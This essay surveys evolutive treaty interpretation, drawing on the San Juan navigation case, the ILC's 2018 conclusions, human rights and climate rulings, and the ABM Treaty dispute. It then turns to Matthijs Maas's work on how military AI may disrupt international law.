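# Evolutive treaty interpretation and whether international law can adapt to AI

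## How a treaty's words can change meaning over time

Evolutive interpretation gives a word in a treaty the meaning it has when someone applies the treaty, on the basis that the states that made the treaty intended its meaning to be able to change. The alternative is to give the word its contemporaneous meaning, the one it had when the states concluded the treaty. The choice can matter a great deal for artificial intelligence, because treaties last for decades and sometimes centuries, and the negotiators of most treaties that might apply to AI had never seen anything like today's systems. If old words can take on new meanings, existing law may cover much of AI; otherwise, states have to negotiate again.

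A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only the states that consent to it. No legislature above them can update the text as time passes. A judge who gives a word a newer, wider meaning may therefore hold a state to something it never accepted, but keeping the old meaning may leave the other side with a bargain that no longer works. Lawyers have worried about this since Gentili and Grotius, who wrote some of the first books on international law around 1600, according to *Static and evolutive treaty interpretation*, a page about Christian Djeffal's book from the Berlin research institute HIIG. There is still "hardly any consensus" on the issue, according to a post on Cambridge University Press's blog.

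Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the general rules of interpretation. Under Article 31, the interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in their context (the rest of the text, including its preamble and annexes) and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, subsequent practice (conduct in applying the treaty that shows such an agreement), and other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use the negotiating records and the circumstances in which the treaty was made as a supplement, mainly to confirm a reading or to help where the text is ambiguous, obscure or absurd. Article 33 covers treaties in more than one language.

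These articles do not set a date for determining the "ordinary meaning" of a treaty's words. The International Law Commission (2022), the United Nations body of jurists that drafted the convention, recalls in the yearbook of its 2018 session that it chose to leave out "the temporal element" in 1966 because a rule covering it fully would have been too hard to write. Courts have therefore had to decide which date applies case by case. In doing so, they apply the Vienna Convention rules very widely. In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), for example, the International Court of Justice applied Articles 31 and 32 as customary law to a treaty of 1858, although one of the two states had never joined the convention.

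### Boats on the San Juan

The leading modern authority is a case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation on the San Juan River. The two countries settled their border by treaty in 1858. Along the lower river, the border follows the Costa Rican bank, so the water is Nicaraguan, but Article VI of the treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation *con objetos de comercio*. By the 1990s, Costa Rican operators were carrying tourists on the river. The two governments disagreed about what Costa Rican boats could do there and how far Nicaragua could regulate them, and in 2005 Costa Rica took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. One question was whether the right covered boats that carry people.

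The Court interpreted the phrase in two parts, starting with *objetos*, which can mean physical things or purposes. Nicaragua read the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would have limited the right to cargo, while Costa Rica read it as "for the purposes of commerce". Nicaragua's reading did not fit the next words in Article VI, "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", because "articles of trade with Nicaragua" makes little sense. The drafters had also used *objetos* to mean purposes in another article, and an unratified peace treaty of 1857 had used the plainer *artículos de comercio* for goods. In 1887, both governments had translated the phrase for an arbitrator as "for the purposes of commerce". The Court accepted Costa Rica's reading of this part because of grammar and context, without relying on any change in meaning over time.

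The word *comercio* was harder to interpret. Nicaragua maintained that in 1858 it meant trade in goods, and that it came to include services such as passenger transport only much later. Costa Rica cited nineteenth-century editions of the Spanish Academy's dictionary, which give a second sense, communication and dealings between peoples, and argued that the word therefore covered even trips by villagers and public officials. The International Court of Justice accepted neither reading. Costa Rica's would have covered nearly every voyage on the river, leaving the drafters no reason to include the phrase. Nicaragua's depended on giving the word its 1858 meaning, so the judges had to decide whether the law requires that.

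The judges began from the parties' common intention when they concluded the treaty. This often leads to the meaning a term had at that time. The Court had applied the original meaning in 1952 to "dispute" in an 1836 treaty between the United States and Morocco, and in 1999 to the "centre of the main channel" of a river in an 1890 treaty. But the judges saw two ways in which a later meaning can count. First, the parties' subsequent practice can amount to a tacit agreement to depart from their original intention. Second, the parties may have deliberately chosen a word whose meaning could change, in which case a judge who applies its present meaning respects their original intention. Evolutive interpretation rests on this second idea.

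States rarely specify whether a word's meaning can evolve, so the Court supplied a presumption. If the parties used a generic term, a broad word whose meaning they must have known was likely to change, and the treaty is for a very long period or "of continuing duration", they "must be presumed, as a general rule" to have intended an evolving meaning. The Court held that *comercio* was generic because it refers to a class of activity. The treaty had no end date, and the border settlement it contained was meant to be permanent. The word's present meaning therefore governed, whatever it had meant in 1858. Carrying passengers, including tourists, for a real price is commerce today, so the right covered it. The right did not cover free carriage or, as a rule, police boats.

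A 2010 case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights (Costa Rica v. Nicaragua)*, described this reading of Article VI as "not of broad import beyond the confines of this case and these parties". That assessment looks wrong in hindsight, at least as to the presumption. The Council of Europe, for example, has relied on the passage to argue that an evolutive reading of the European Convention on Human Rights reflects the parties' intention rather than departing from it.

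The vote on passengers and tourists was unanimous, but two judges reached that result without the presumption. In *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume*, Guillaume doubted that the Court should have used it. (A party appoints a judge ad hoc for a single case.) He noted that the Court had not applied it to "dispute" in the Morocco case, and that other presumptions conflicted with it. One is that states have in mind the law of their own day, which is the only law they can know, and another is that limits on a state's sovereignty are to be read narrowly in case of doubt. He also noted that in 1858 boatmen on the San Juan were already taking paying emigrants from the east coast of the United States on their way to California. He was inclined to think that the drafters had meant to include passengers all along, and he saw no reason to treat tourists differently from other paying passengers.

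Skotnikov (2009), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Skotnikov*, read the history the opposite way. The main definition in the Academy's 1852 dictionary concerned buying, selling and exchanging things, and an 1868 commercial treaty between the two states dealt only with goods. Neither side had produced evidence that the parties wanted the word to evolve when they signed the 1858 treaty, and he found it unlikely that Nicaragua would have accepted a limit on its own sovereignty that could grow by itself. He thought the majority had applied its earlier case law mechanically. He relied instead on subsequent practice. Costa Rican operators had run tourist boats for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had regulated them without protest, though it repeatedly protested about police boats. In 1994 the two countries' tourism ministers had also signed an understanding on the subject.

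Costa Rica would have won without the presumption, on either judge's reasoning, so the outcome lends it little support. Guillaume needed historical evidence that the word's original meaning already covered the activity, and Skotnikov needed years of toleration and a signed document. The majority needed only a broad word and a long-lasting treaty. The majority's route is much the quickest for anything really new, but it is also the least tied to what the states can be shown to have agreed.

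### Where the presumption came from

The Court had been moving towards it for nearly forty years. In its 1971 advisory opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, it had to interpret Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, under which certain powers governed former colonies as a "sacred trust". The judges repeated that an instrument must be read according to the parties' intentions at the time, but they held that concepts such as the "well-being and development" of peoples were "by definition evolutionary". They relied on what states and United Nations organs had done since the Covenant to conclude that, by 1971, the trust's ultimate objective was self-determination and independence. The Court did not yet apply a presumption that meanings evolve; the words in this case were open-ended on their face.

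Greece had joined a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes with a reservation excluding disputes about its "territorial status". In *Aegean Sea* (1978), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether that phrase covered the continental shelf, a legal concept that emerged after the reservation was made. The Court held that it did. Because Greece had used the phrase as a generic term, "the presumption necessarily arises" that its meaning was intended to follow the law as it developed, especially in a treaty of the most general kind and of continuing duration. As a result, Greece, which had brought the case, lost it on jurisdiction. An evolving term can therefore widen an exception to states' obligations as well as the obligations themselves.

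In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), about a system of dams on the Danube, the judges had less to presume because the drafters had provided for change in the treaty itself. The 1977 treaty between Hungary and Czechoslovakia contained articles on protecting water quality and nature, and the Court described them as "evolving provisions" through which the parties could bring new environmental norms into their joint plan for the works. The 2009 judgment took the reasoning of *Aegean Sea*, which concerned one state's reservation, and turned it into a general rule for treaty terms.

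### A railway, and no generic term

Unlike these cases, which all depended on the meaning of a word or concept, the *Iron Rhine* arbitration of 2005 concerned technical change, which makes it a more suggestive precedent for technology. Belgium had a right, dating from an 1839 treaty with the Netherlands, to a transport link across Dutch territory towards Germany, and it wanted to restore the old railway line to modern standards. The tribunal said that the case involved no conceptual or generic term, but rather "new technical developments relating to the operation and capacity of the railway". It still interpreted the treaty evolutively because, as Guillaume summarises the award, the text could only then apply effectively in the light of its object and purpose. The International Law Commission concludes from the award that even rather technical rules may need an evolutive reading where a long-lived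 cross-border arrangement has to remain viable.

The award bases its evolutive reading on the treaty's purpose, whereas the San Juan case relied on a generic word. This is a large step, since almost any treaty has a purpose that some new technology might serve or threaten. But the technology in question, heavier and faster trains on a transit line, was a better version of what the two states had already provided for. It is also a single arbitral award between two neighbours, and it would be a stretch to cite it for a technology that does something the parties had never thought of regulating.

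### What the International Law Commission would and would not say

In 2018 the Commission finished thirteen conclusions on how later agreements and practice affect the reading of treaties. Under Conclusion 8, such agreements and practice "may assist in determining whether or not the presumed intention of the parties" when they concluded the treaty was to give a term "a meaning which is capable of evolving over time".

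In its commentary, the International Law Commission takes no position on whether a contemporaneous or an evolutive approach is better in general, and it counsels "some caution" before adopting an evolutive approach in a given case. It treats evolutive interpretation as a result of applying the ordinary Vienna Convention rules, not as a separate method, so any change in a term's meaning must be established under those rules. The parties' "presumed intention" is likewise the intention identified by applying those rules, not a separate historical intention to be found in the archives.

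Later practice can broaden a treaty term or keep its meaning fixed. A New Zealand court read "custody rights" in a 1980 convention on child abduction to include rights that exist in fact and not only in law, because legislation and judgments in several countries had done the same. The United States Supreme Court looked at what the parties to a 1929 convention on air travel had done since then and held that "bodily injury" did not cover purely mental harm. International courts also differ in how readily they let a term's meaning change. The European Court of Human Rights treats its convention as a "living instrument" and reads it in light of present-day conditions, whereas the appeal body of the World Trade Organization has only occasionally read a term evolutively, most famously "natural resources".

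The International Law Commission's record of its 2018 debate shows that several members were uneasy with the wording. Shinya Murase objected that stressing the parties' presumed intention at the time of conclusion put original intent above everything else, and so revived the doctrinal choice the Commission had meant to avoid. Nilüfer Oral thought the text could be read as a hurdle, allowing evolutive interpretation only after proof that the parties had contemplated it. Given the commentary, she was content to keep the text, but would have dropped the word "presumed". Claudio Grossman Guiloff wanted to remove every reference to intention because he feared inviting inquiries into what the parties had in mind. The Commission kept the phrase. Gilberto Saboia recalled that the project had begun as "Treaties over time", and that the Commission had narrowed it because the subject proved too complex.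 The result offers guidance on one kind of evidence and leaves the underlying question about as open as it was in 1966.

### New objects, changed meanings and gaps

Discussions of how old treaties apply to new things often conflate three situations that require different legal analysis. Suppose two states agreed in 1900 that boats from either state could use a shared river for commerce, and that "commerce" then meant trade in goods.

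A word in a treaty can apply to a new object without changing its meaning. Nobody in 1900 had seen an electric barge, but a lawyer of that year would have called it a boat once someone had explained it. No doctrine of changing meaning is needed in such a case, because a judge who insists on the meaning the word had when the treaty was made reaches the same answer as one who does not.

The next example is a ferry that sells tickets to day trippers. Ferries existed in 1900, but we are supposing that nobody then called this business "commerce", though everyone does today. The word's meaning has changed, so the ferry has a right to pass only if the word in the treaty takes its current meaning, through either the presumption or subsequent practice.

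Then a company starts flying parcels along the river by drone. This is plainly commerce, but the treaty has a gap, because a drone is not a "boat" in the English of 1900 or of today.

The lines are less firm than the example suggests, because they depend largely on how abstractly one states the original meaning. If *comercio* in 1858 meant trade in goods, its meaning had to change to cover the tourist boat on the San Juan. If it meant carrying things or people for profit, which is close to Guillaume's view, the boat was a new object that the original meaning already covered. A 1989 award between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal, which Guillaume also discusses, shows how close a changed meaning can be to a gap. The tribunal held that a 1960 maritime boundary agreement divided the continental shelf as later law came to define it, since the concept already existed in 1960 and was "dynamic". But it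 held that the agreement did not divide exclusive economic zones, since that concept did not yet exist.

The presumption also has a weak point in the word "generic". Torp Helmersen (2013), in *Evolutive treaty interpretation* (*European Journal of Legal Studies*), argues from linguistics that the International Court of Justice defines the term inconsistently. If a generic term is one that refers to a class of activity, many ordinary nouns qualify. "Dispute" looks at least as generic as "commerce", yet the Court kept "dispute" to its original meaning while allowing the meaning of "commerce" to change. Boundary treaties are about as permanent as treaties get, but courts have still held "mouth" and "water-parting" to their old senses. Since duration can't explain the difference between these cases, the label "generic" has to, and a judge may be tempted to apply it after deciding how the case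 should come out.

Torp Helmersen adds that evolutive interpretation suits vague words, not ambiguous ones. Later usage can show where the unclear boundary of a vague word now lies, but the passage of time gives no reason to prefer one of an ambiguous word's two distinct senses. *Objetos* could mean either goods or purposes, and the Court settled which by reading the rest of the sentence. Torp Helmersen also warns against confusing evolutive interpretation with the Vienna Convention's reference to other relevant rules of law. It is unresolved whether that reference covers only the rules in force when the parties adopted the treaty or also later ones.

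Evolutive interpretation doesn't help when a treaty has a gap, because there is no word to reinterpret. The Court tried to fill such a gap in the San Juan judgment. About 450 people lived along the Costa Rican bank and used the river to reach schools and doctors, which the Court did not count as commerce. The judges held that the two states could not have meant to cut these people off from the river when they drew the border along its bank in 1858. They inferred from the treaty as a whole a minimal right of passage for the villagers and for official boats bringing them essential services. Guillaume found this reasoning "extremely weak" and thought the two governments had, at most, a duty to negotiate. Skotnikov accepted that Nicaragua should respect the villagers' long-standing habit of travelling by river, but not that the treaty gave them a right to do so. He wrote of Costa Rica's wish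 to send official boats that needs "do not translate into rights", and quoted the Court's 1950 statement that its duty is "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them".

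## Where interpretation ends and amendment begins

An amendment changes the treaty, so it needs the parties' consent, usually through a procedure the treaty lays down. An interpretation needs no new consent, because in theory it only works out what the parties have already agreed. States therefore have good reason to call a change an interpretation if they want it and an amendment if they don't.

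The main objection to evolutive interpretation is that a treaty binds a state only to what that state accepted. On this view, a reading the state did not foresee would bind it to something it never accepted, so the reading needs the state's fresh consent through an amendment or a new treaty. Judge Skotnikov's doubts about Nicaragua's consent in the San Juan case were a version of this argument.

The usual reply is to dispute the second step. States consent to a text, and that consent isn't limited to the cases they had in mind when they signed it. A state that accepts a term whose meaning it must expect to change, such as "commerce", could have insisted on the narrower "trade in goods". Since it didn't, its original consent extends to the later meaning.

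This reply works well when there is some sign that the parties left the term open on purpose. It is weaker when the only sign is the breadth of the word, because the consent it relies on is then only presumed, under the San Juan case. It fails where the parties wrote something closed, such as a number, an exhaustive list or an express exception. It also leaves open who decides what the term has come to mean. A government may accept that the meaning of "pollution" will change over time without agreeing that a majority of the other parties can decide how it has changed.

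### The presumption against amendment

Article 38 of the International Law Commission's 1966 draft for the Vienna Convention would have allowed the parties to modify a treaty through practice that established their agreement to do so. At the Vienna conference, states deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many writers concluded that the states had declined to address the matter, and that customary law still allows modification by practice. Courts have been more cautious than these writers. The International Court of Justice has said of a boundary treaty that modification by practice "cannot be wholly precluded as a possibility in law", but by 2018 it had never explicitly found that practice had modified a treaty. It preferred to interpret the treaty's words broadly enough to fit the practice.

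Under conclusion 7(3) of the Commission's 2018 conclusions, an interpreter presumes that parties who reach a later agreement about a treaty, or follow a practice in applying it, intend to interpret the treaty and not to amend or modify it. The paragraph adds that the possibility of amending a treaty by practice "has not been generally recognized", and it does not change the existing rules on amendment.

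States disagreed about how far practice can modify a treaty. Nolte (2018), the Commission's special rapporteur, reviewed their comments in *Fifth report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice*. He counted seven states that favoured a broad approach to modification by practice, including Germany, Italy and Argentina, and nine that favoured a restrictive one, including China, Russia, Japan and Spain. Romania and Italy wanted to delete the sentence about general recognition to leave more room for change. France and the United States asked for a clearer distinction between interpreting and modifying, while Germany and Spain accepted that the line was often nearly impossible to draw. Nolte recommended keeping the paragraph unchanged because its wording expressed the widest agreement available.

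The presumption that parties are interpreting a treaty, not amending it, protects amendment procedures less than it seems to. In support of the presumption, the International Law Commission notes growing concern since the Vienna conference that states should not use informal means to get round a treaty's own amendment procedure, and that change by practice causes difficulties under national constitutions. But it also observes that states and courts allow the parties wide scope to interpret a treaty by later agreement, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of its words. The parties can therefore depart far from that meaning before anyone calls the result an amendment. If all of them agree, the objection based on consent has little force at the international level, though a parliament that approved the original text may still feel bypassed.

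### When a court decides

In 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man sentenced fifteen-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assault. The 1950 European Convention on Human Rights prohibits "degrading" punishment but does not define it. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held that the birching was degrading. The court called the convention a "living instrument" and said it could not help being influenced by commonly accepted standards of penal policy in Council of Europe member states. It did not ask whether the United Kingdom had agreed to the newer standard.

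The consent reply is fairly strong here, since applying the word "degrading" requires a judgement, and a state that promises not to degrade people can hardly have meant only by the standards of 1950. The same court's death penalty cases are much harder to defend in this way. Article 2 of the convention contained an express exception for capital punishment. In *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom*, a 2010 judgment that the International Law Commission discusses, the court noted that all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing the death penalty in all circumstances, and that all but three of those had ratified it. The court found that these figures, together with a consistent moratorium on executions, were "strongly indicative that Article 2 has been amended". It therefore inferred what it called an amendment, although a few states had not ratified the protocol that would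 have bound them to the same result.

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has taken the opposite position, refusing any interpretation that would modify an obligation. Under its governing rules, rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the trade agreements. The International Law Commission concludes from this contrast that whether practice can modify a treaty depends largely on the treaty itself. So when states set up a court, the powers they give it can matter as much to their consent as the wording of the treaty it will interpret.

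In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that greenhouse gas emissions from human activity are "pollution of the marine environment" under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention defines the term to cover the introduction by humans, "directly or indirectly", of "substances or energy" into the sea, if harm to marine life or certain other damage is likely to result. Carbon dioxide that the sea absorbs is a substance and the extra heat is energy, so the emissions fit this definition even though most people think of marine pollution as oil or waste. In its July 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice gave the tribunal's interpretation "great weight" and reached the same result by applying the definition. Participants had argued that the convention was open to evolutive interpretation, but the Court did not need it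 on this point.

The tribunal therefore applied an old definition to a process that scientists now understand better. A lawyer of 1982 who knew today's climate science could have given the same answer, as with the electric barge on the imaginary river. Even so, the burden on states has grown. The convention requires parties to take the measures "necessary" to prevent, reduce and control pollution, and the International Court of Justice held that what is necessary depends partly on the best available science. It added that complying with the climate treaties does not necessarily satisfy this duty. A government that ratified the convention decades ago may well not have expected this. If an unforeseen burden were enough to require fresh consent, even this reading would require it, although no word has changed its meaning. That is a good reason to think that the objection, as it is usually put,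 is too broad.

### When the parties disagree

Some of a treaty's parties may be unable to settle its meaning without the agreement of the rest, as *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) shows. Australia brought the case against Japan in the International Court of Justice over Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention, which lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia, with New Zealand intervening, argued that a government could allow lethal methods only when no others were available. It relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, the body of member states that administers the convention. The Court replied that many of these resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they were neither a subsequent agreement on the meaning of Article VIII nor subsequent practice that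 established one. The judges also thought that the resolutions did not go as far as Australia claimed. Japan still lost, because the Court found that the design and implementation of its programme were not reasonable in relation to the stated scientific aims, so the permits fell outside Article VIII.

By contrast, the parties to the Paris Agreement have changed its meaning without amending it. The 2015 text commits them to holding global warming "well below" 2°C and to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. Someone reading only that text would probably take 2°C as the primary goal. Decisions of the parties' conference in 2021 and 2023 emphasized the 1.5°C limit instead. The International Court of Justice held that these decisions express the parties' "agreement in substance" and are subsequent agreements about the treaty's interpretation, which make 1.5°C the "agreed primary temperature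 goal". Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, treats this finding as central to the opinion.

The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) falls between these two cases. The International Labour Organization's 1948 convention on freedom of association does not mention strikes. The organization's supervisory bodies gradually read a right to strike into it, and employers' representatives had disputed that reading since 1989. The Court found that a "significant majority" of the parties accepted the right, but it followed *Whaling* in finding that the clear opposition of a number of states prevented it from treating the parties' practice as an agreement. It then held, by ten votes to four, that the convention nevertheless protects the right to strike.

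The judges reached this conclusion mainly through the ordinary meaning of the text. The convention gives unions the right to organise their "activities", and a strike is an activity, so the opinion does not depend on the word having changed its meaning since 1948. They also drew on two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966, although some parties to the labour convention have joined neither. The International Court of Justice considered that rules adopted by enough states can show a common understanding even among states outside the treaty that contains them. For Saint Lucia, one of four such states, the Court relied on the absence of any sign that the country had objected. The Court used the practice of the majority of states only at the end, as a supplementary means of confirming the result. A court can therefore find a meaning in a broad word even when a state's objection prevents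 later practice from establishing that meaning.

The dissenting judges raised the current form of the consent objection. Judge Tomka argued that the majority had stretched the convention beyond what states had agreed, while Judge Xue saw "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation", according to Global Issues' *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026) reports that Tomka also thought the drafting history left "little doubt" that the drafters intended no such right. He had some evidence for this. In 1948 the International Labour Office, the organization's secretariat, noted that several governments regarded the draft as dealing only with freedom of association and not with strikes, and it thought them justified. The majority called the record inconclusive because most of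 the discussion had concerned public officials. That fairly describes the questionnaire governments had answered, but it does not fully answer the secretariat's remark. The opinion adds little on evolving meaning because the judges treated strikes as something the text could already cover.

### Lasers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

All these disputes were about whether to extend a treaty. An arms control dispute in the 1980s shows that a government can also use reinterpretation to loosen a limit on itself. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article V prohibited both countries from developing, testing or deploying anti-ballistic missile systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. Article II defined such a system by its purpose, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and described it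 as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

The negotiators knew that other technologies, such as lasers, might one day do the same job. In an agreed statement attached to the treaty, they provided that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits on them and adopt those limits by amending the treaty. Until 1985 American governments took the treaty to ban developing or testing space-based defences of any kind. On this reading, the parties could develop and test systems using new principles only if they were fixed and land-based, and could not deploy even those without an amendment.

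President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, included research on space-based lasers. In October 1985 his administration adopted what became known as the "broad" reading of the ABM Treaty, developed by the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer. He argued that "currently consisting of" limited the definition to the components of 1972, so Article V did not cover newer technologies. In his view, only the agreed statement covered them, and it restricted their deployment but not their development or testing. The reading gave the United States broad freedom by interpreting the definition narrowly.

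Sofaer's one good argument was that the agreed statement looks unnecessary if the definition already covered future technology. But Article III allowed each side a few fixed, land-based systems, and on the traditional reading the statement made sure that neither could use new technology to get round those limits. The word "currently" also fits the traditional reading better, since it suggests that the list of components could change while the purpose stayed the same. The episode is a warning for anyone drafting a treaty on AI, because if the definition names the techniques of the day, a party that wants to escape may argue that it covers nothing else.

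No court had jurisdiction over the dispute, and the Soviet Union rejected the new reading. The most effective resistance came from the United States Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the record of the 1972 hearings and concluded in 1987 that the Nixon administration had presented the traditional reading and that the Senate had consented on that basis. In his view, a later president could not adopt another meaning alone. The consent objection had now arisen between two branches of one government. Congress refused to fund tests that depended on the broad reading, and the Reagan administration kept its programme within the older limits, though it insisted that its interpretation was legally justified. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading. The United States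 withdrew from the treaty in 2002, under a clause that allowed either side to leave on six months' notice.

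## Maas on military AI and law that survives innovation

The dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty concerned one definition and one family of weapons. In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (2019), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar now at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), asked more generally how states could govern military AI in ways that withstand later developments in the technology or adapt to them. He called this "innovation-proof governance".

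Maas thought much of the international debate at the time focused too narrowly on lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", and on keeping them under "meaningful human control". Armed forces can use AI for many other purposes, so states might agree on rules for autonomous weapons and then find that the rules no longer fit the technology.

An air force could use software that ranks possible targets but never fires anything. An officer would approve each strike, perhaps after looking at the screen for a few seconds. A ban on weapons that attack without human action would not cover this software, and the officer's approval might satisfy a rule requiring human control even if the software had in effect made the choice. Maas's worry on this point remains relevant. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, describe militaries worldwide as increasingly using AI for intelligence,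 surveillance, logistics, targeting and decision support.

Maas then discusses two objections to innovation-proof governance and compares the advantages and shortcomings of three approaches to it. He offers considerations, rather than a definitive blueprint, for strategies to keep military AI "lawful, ethical, stabilizing, and safe". Those aims can conflict, since every strike might be lawful even if the technology as a whole made war more likely. A treaty that regulates how armies conduct attacks would do little to reduce that risk.

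### Direct and indirect disruption

Maas distinguishes two ways in which new military AI can disrupt existing international law. Direct disruption happens when a new capability does not fit the law's categories. For example, lawyers could disagree about whether a treaty on "weapons" covers the target-ranking software, which only advises. Indirect disruption happens when AI changes the risks that the law has to deal with, or the incentives or values of the states developing the AI. It can occur even when the law's categories still fit.

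Suppose two nuclear powers have agreed to cap their warheads, and each relies on submarines that the other can't find. Then AI becomes good enough at analysing sonar and satellite data to find the submarines. The treaty's words still mean what they did before, but a state that fears losing its submarines in a surprise attack now has a reason to want more warheads than the treaty allows.

Maas's distinction helps show what evolutive interpretation can do, although his abstract for the article does not mention the doctrine. Some cases of direct disruption are as easy as the electric barge on the imaginary river. Others require reading a word in its current meaning, which evolutive interpretation may allow. If the treaty has a gap, the states need a new rule.

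On Algocracy's podcast *AI and the Future of International Law*, Maas and the philosopher John Danaher discussed how AI may make the law uncertain, over-inclusive or obsolete. Interpreters can do much to reduce uncertainty. They can also narrow an over-inclusive rule somewhat by reading its broad terms in light of the treaty's purpose. Obsolescence is harder to fix through interpretation, because the meaning of an obsolete rule may already be clear.

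Favaretto Salvador (2026) treats legal obsolescence as a failure of law caused by unanticipated change, and takes an example from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. California law contained presumptions about who a child's father was because evidence of paternity was once impossible to get. Paternity tests removed that reason and made the presumptions obsolete, even though their meaning was still clear. California eventually revised them.

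A state legislature can change the law by passing a new one. Treaties, as Christina Binder observes, inherently tend to "freeze" the law when states adopt them, whereas customary law can change with what states do and what they believe the law requires.

### When states no longer want the rule

An old rule on neutrality shows how little interpretation may be able to do at that stage. Under Article 11 of the 1907 Hague Convention V, a neutral state that receives troops from a warring side on its territory must intern them, holding them so that they cannot rejoin the fighting. According to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*, on the law of armed conflict, few states have ever done so, and fewer still have complained when others did not. Warring states now routinely station troops in neutral countries or move troops through them. The rule is "effectively a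 dead letter", though no state has taken formal steps to end it.

No change in the meaning of "troops" or "intern" explains this, so a judge would reach the same answer using either the 1907 meanings or today's. Nor could anyone sensibly say that later practice has made "shall intern" mean "may leave alone", since that would modify the treaty rather than interpret it. Although the example doesn't involve AI or any other new technology, it shows that a rule can lose its force while its wording stays the same. Such a rule fits the title of Rebecca Crootof's essay on treaties and new technologies, *Jurisprudential space junk*.

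Interpretation may still help with some kinds of indirect disruption. Maas's category includes changes in risks, values and incentives, and a court can respond to some of these more fully than others.

Changes in risk are the easiest to absorb, provided the treaty sets a standard instead of a fixed rule like the numerical cap on warheads. The Law of the Sea convention requires "necessary" measures against pollution, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2024 that what is necessary depends partly on the best available science. A treaty that required "necessary" safeguards on military software could likewise require more as the software became more dangerous, without any word changing its meaning.

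Values can also affect interpretation through a treaty's wording. In the birching case, the court read "degrading" more strictly as European opinion changed. But if AI made constant surveillance seem normal, governments might argue that a ban on "arbitrary" interference with privacy now prohibits less than it used to. Interpreting treaties by current standards gives courts no obvious way to prefer better standards over worse ones.

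Reading a treaty correctly does not give a state an incentive to obey it, and a demanding reading may give a reluctant state a reason to leave. The traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prevailed in Washington, but it protected the treaty's limits only until the United States withdrew.

There is some sign of the same reluctance over military AI. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, part of a series on the responsible military use of AI, the United States and China both refused to sign a non-binding declaration, according to ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a state that declines a new commitment may still honour its old ones, and officials from the two countries resumed talks on AI that May, as Kritski and Almeida (2026) note in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*. Still, it would be odd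 to expect a court to read into an old treaty a limit that both governments had just refused to accept even as a political promise.

### Development, displacement and destruction

Two months after the article on military AI, Maas (2019) extended the argument to the whole international legal order in *International Law Does Not Compute*. He again separated direct changes, such as new entities and new kinds of behaviour, from indirect shifts in incentives or values. He then considered that the law might develop as states and courts adapt it to AI. AI might also displace it by taking over work that lawyers, diplomats and judges now do, or help destroy it by eroding the rules or the willingness of states to follow them.

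Maas thought that development was possible in principle and displacement unlikely. He regarded destruction as the likely outcome in practice, partly because the gaps would be hard to patch and partly because powerful states would lose reasons to comply. The first reason looks overstated for international law as a whole. Courts have since read a 1982 definition of marine pollution to include greenhouse gases, and a labour convention to cover strikes, which it never mentions. But both questions could be brought to a court, and states seldom let courts decide what weapons they may build. The second reason is more serious because it is the part of indirect disruption that interpretation does least to address.

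In later work Maas gave more attention to AI as a tool of international law. His doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, submitted in 2020, divides the subject into three kinds of change. The first, "sociotechnical change", covers his original problem of old rules that no longer fit, as new AI capabilities constantly put pressure on earlier treaties and institutions. The second, "governance disruption", mainly concerns the use of AI to support or contest the making, monitoring and enforcement of treaties. The third is the shift in global governance from comprehensive treaties towards scattered and often informal institutions. About two years later he wrote that most of his analysis had held up, though he might refine some of the conclusions.

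Maas then devoted a paper, *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (2021), to the possibility he had called unlikely. He describes how states might automate rule-making and dispute settlement, or the monitoring and enforcement of treaties. In a more radical version, technical systems would control states' behaviour directly and replace legal rules. He lists ten roles that AI could play, some with opposing effects. For example, AI might act as a "patch" for conflicts between separate bodies of law, or as an "accelerator" of them. It might also drive shifts in values, or serve as an "asymmetric weapon" that helps some states contest the legal order.

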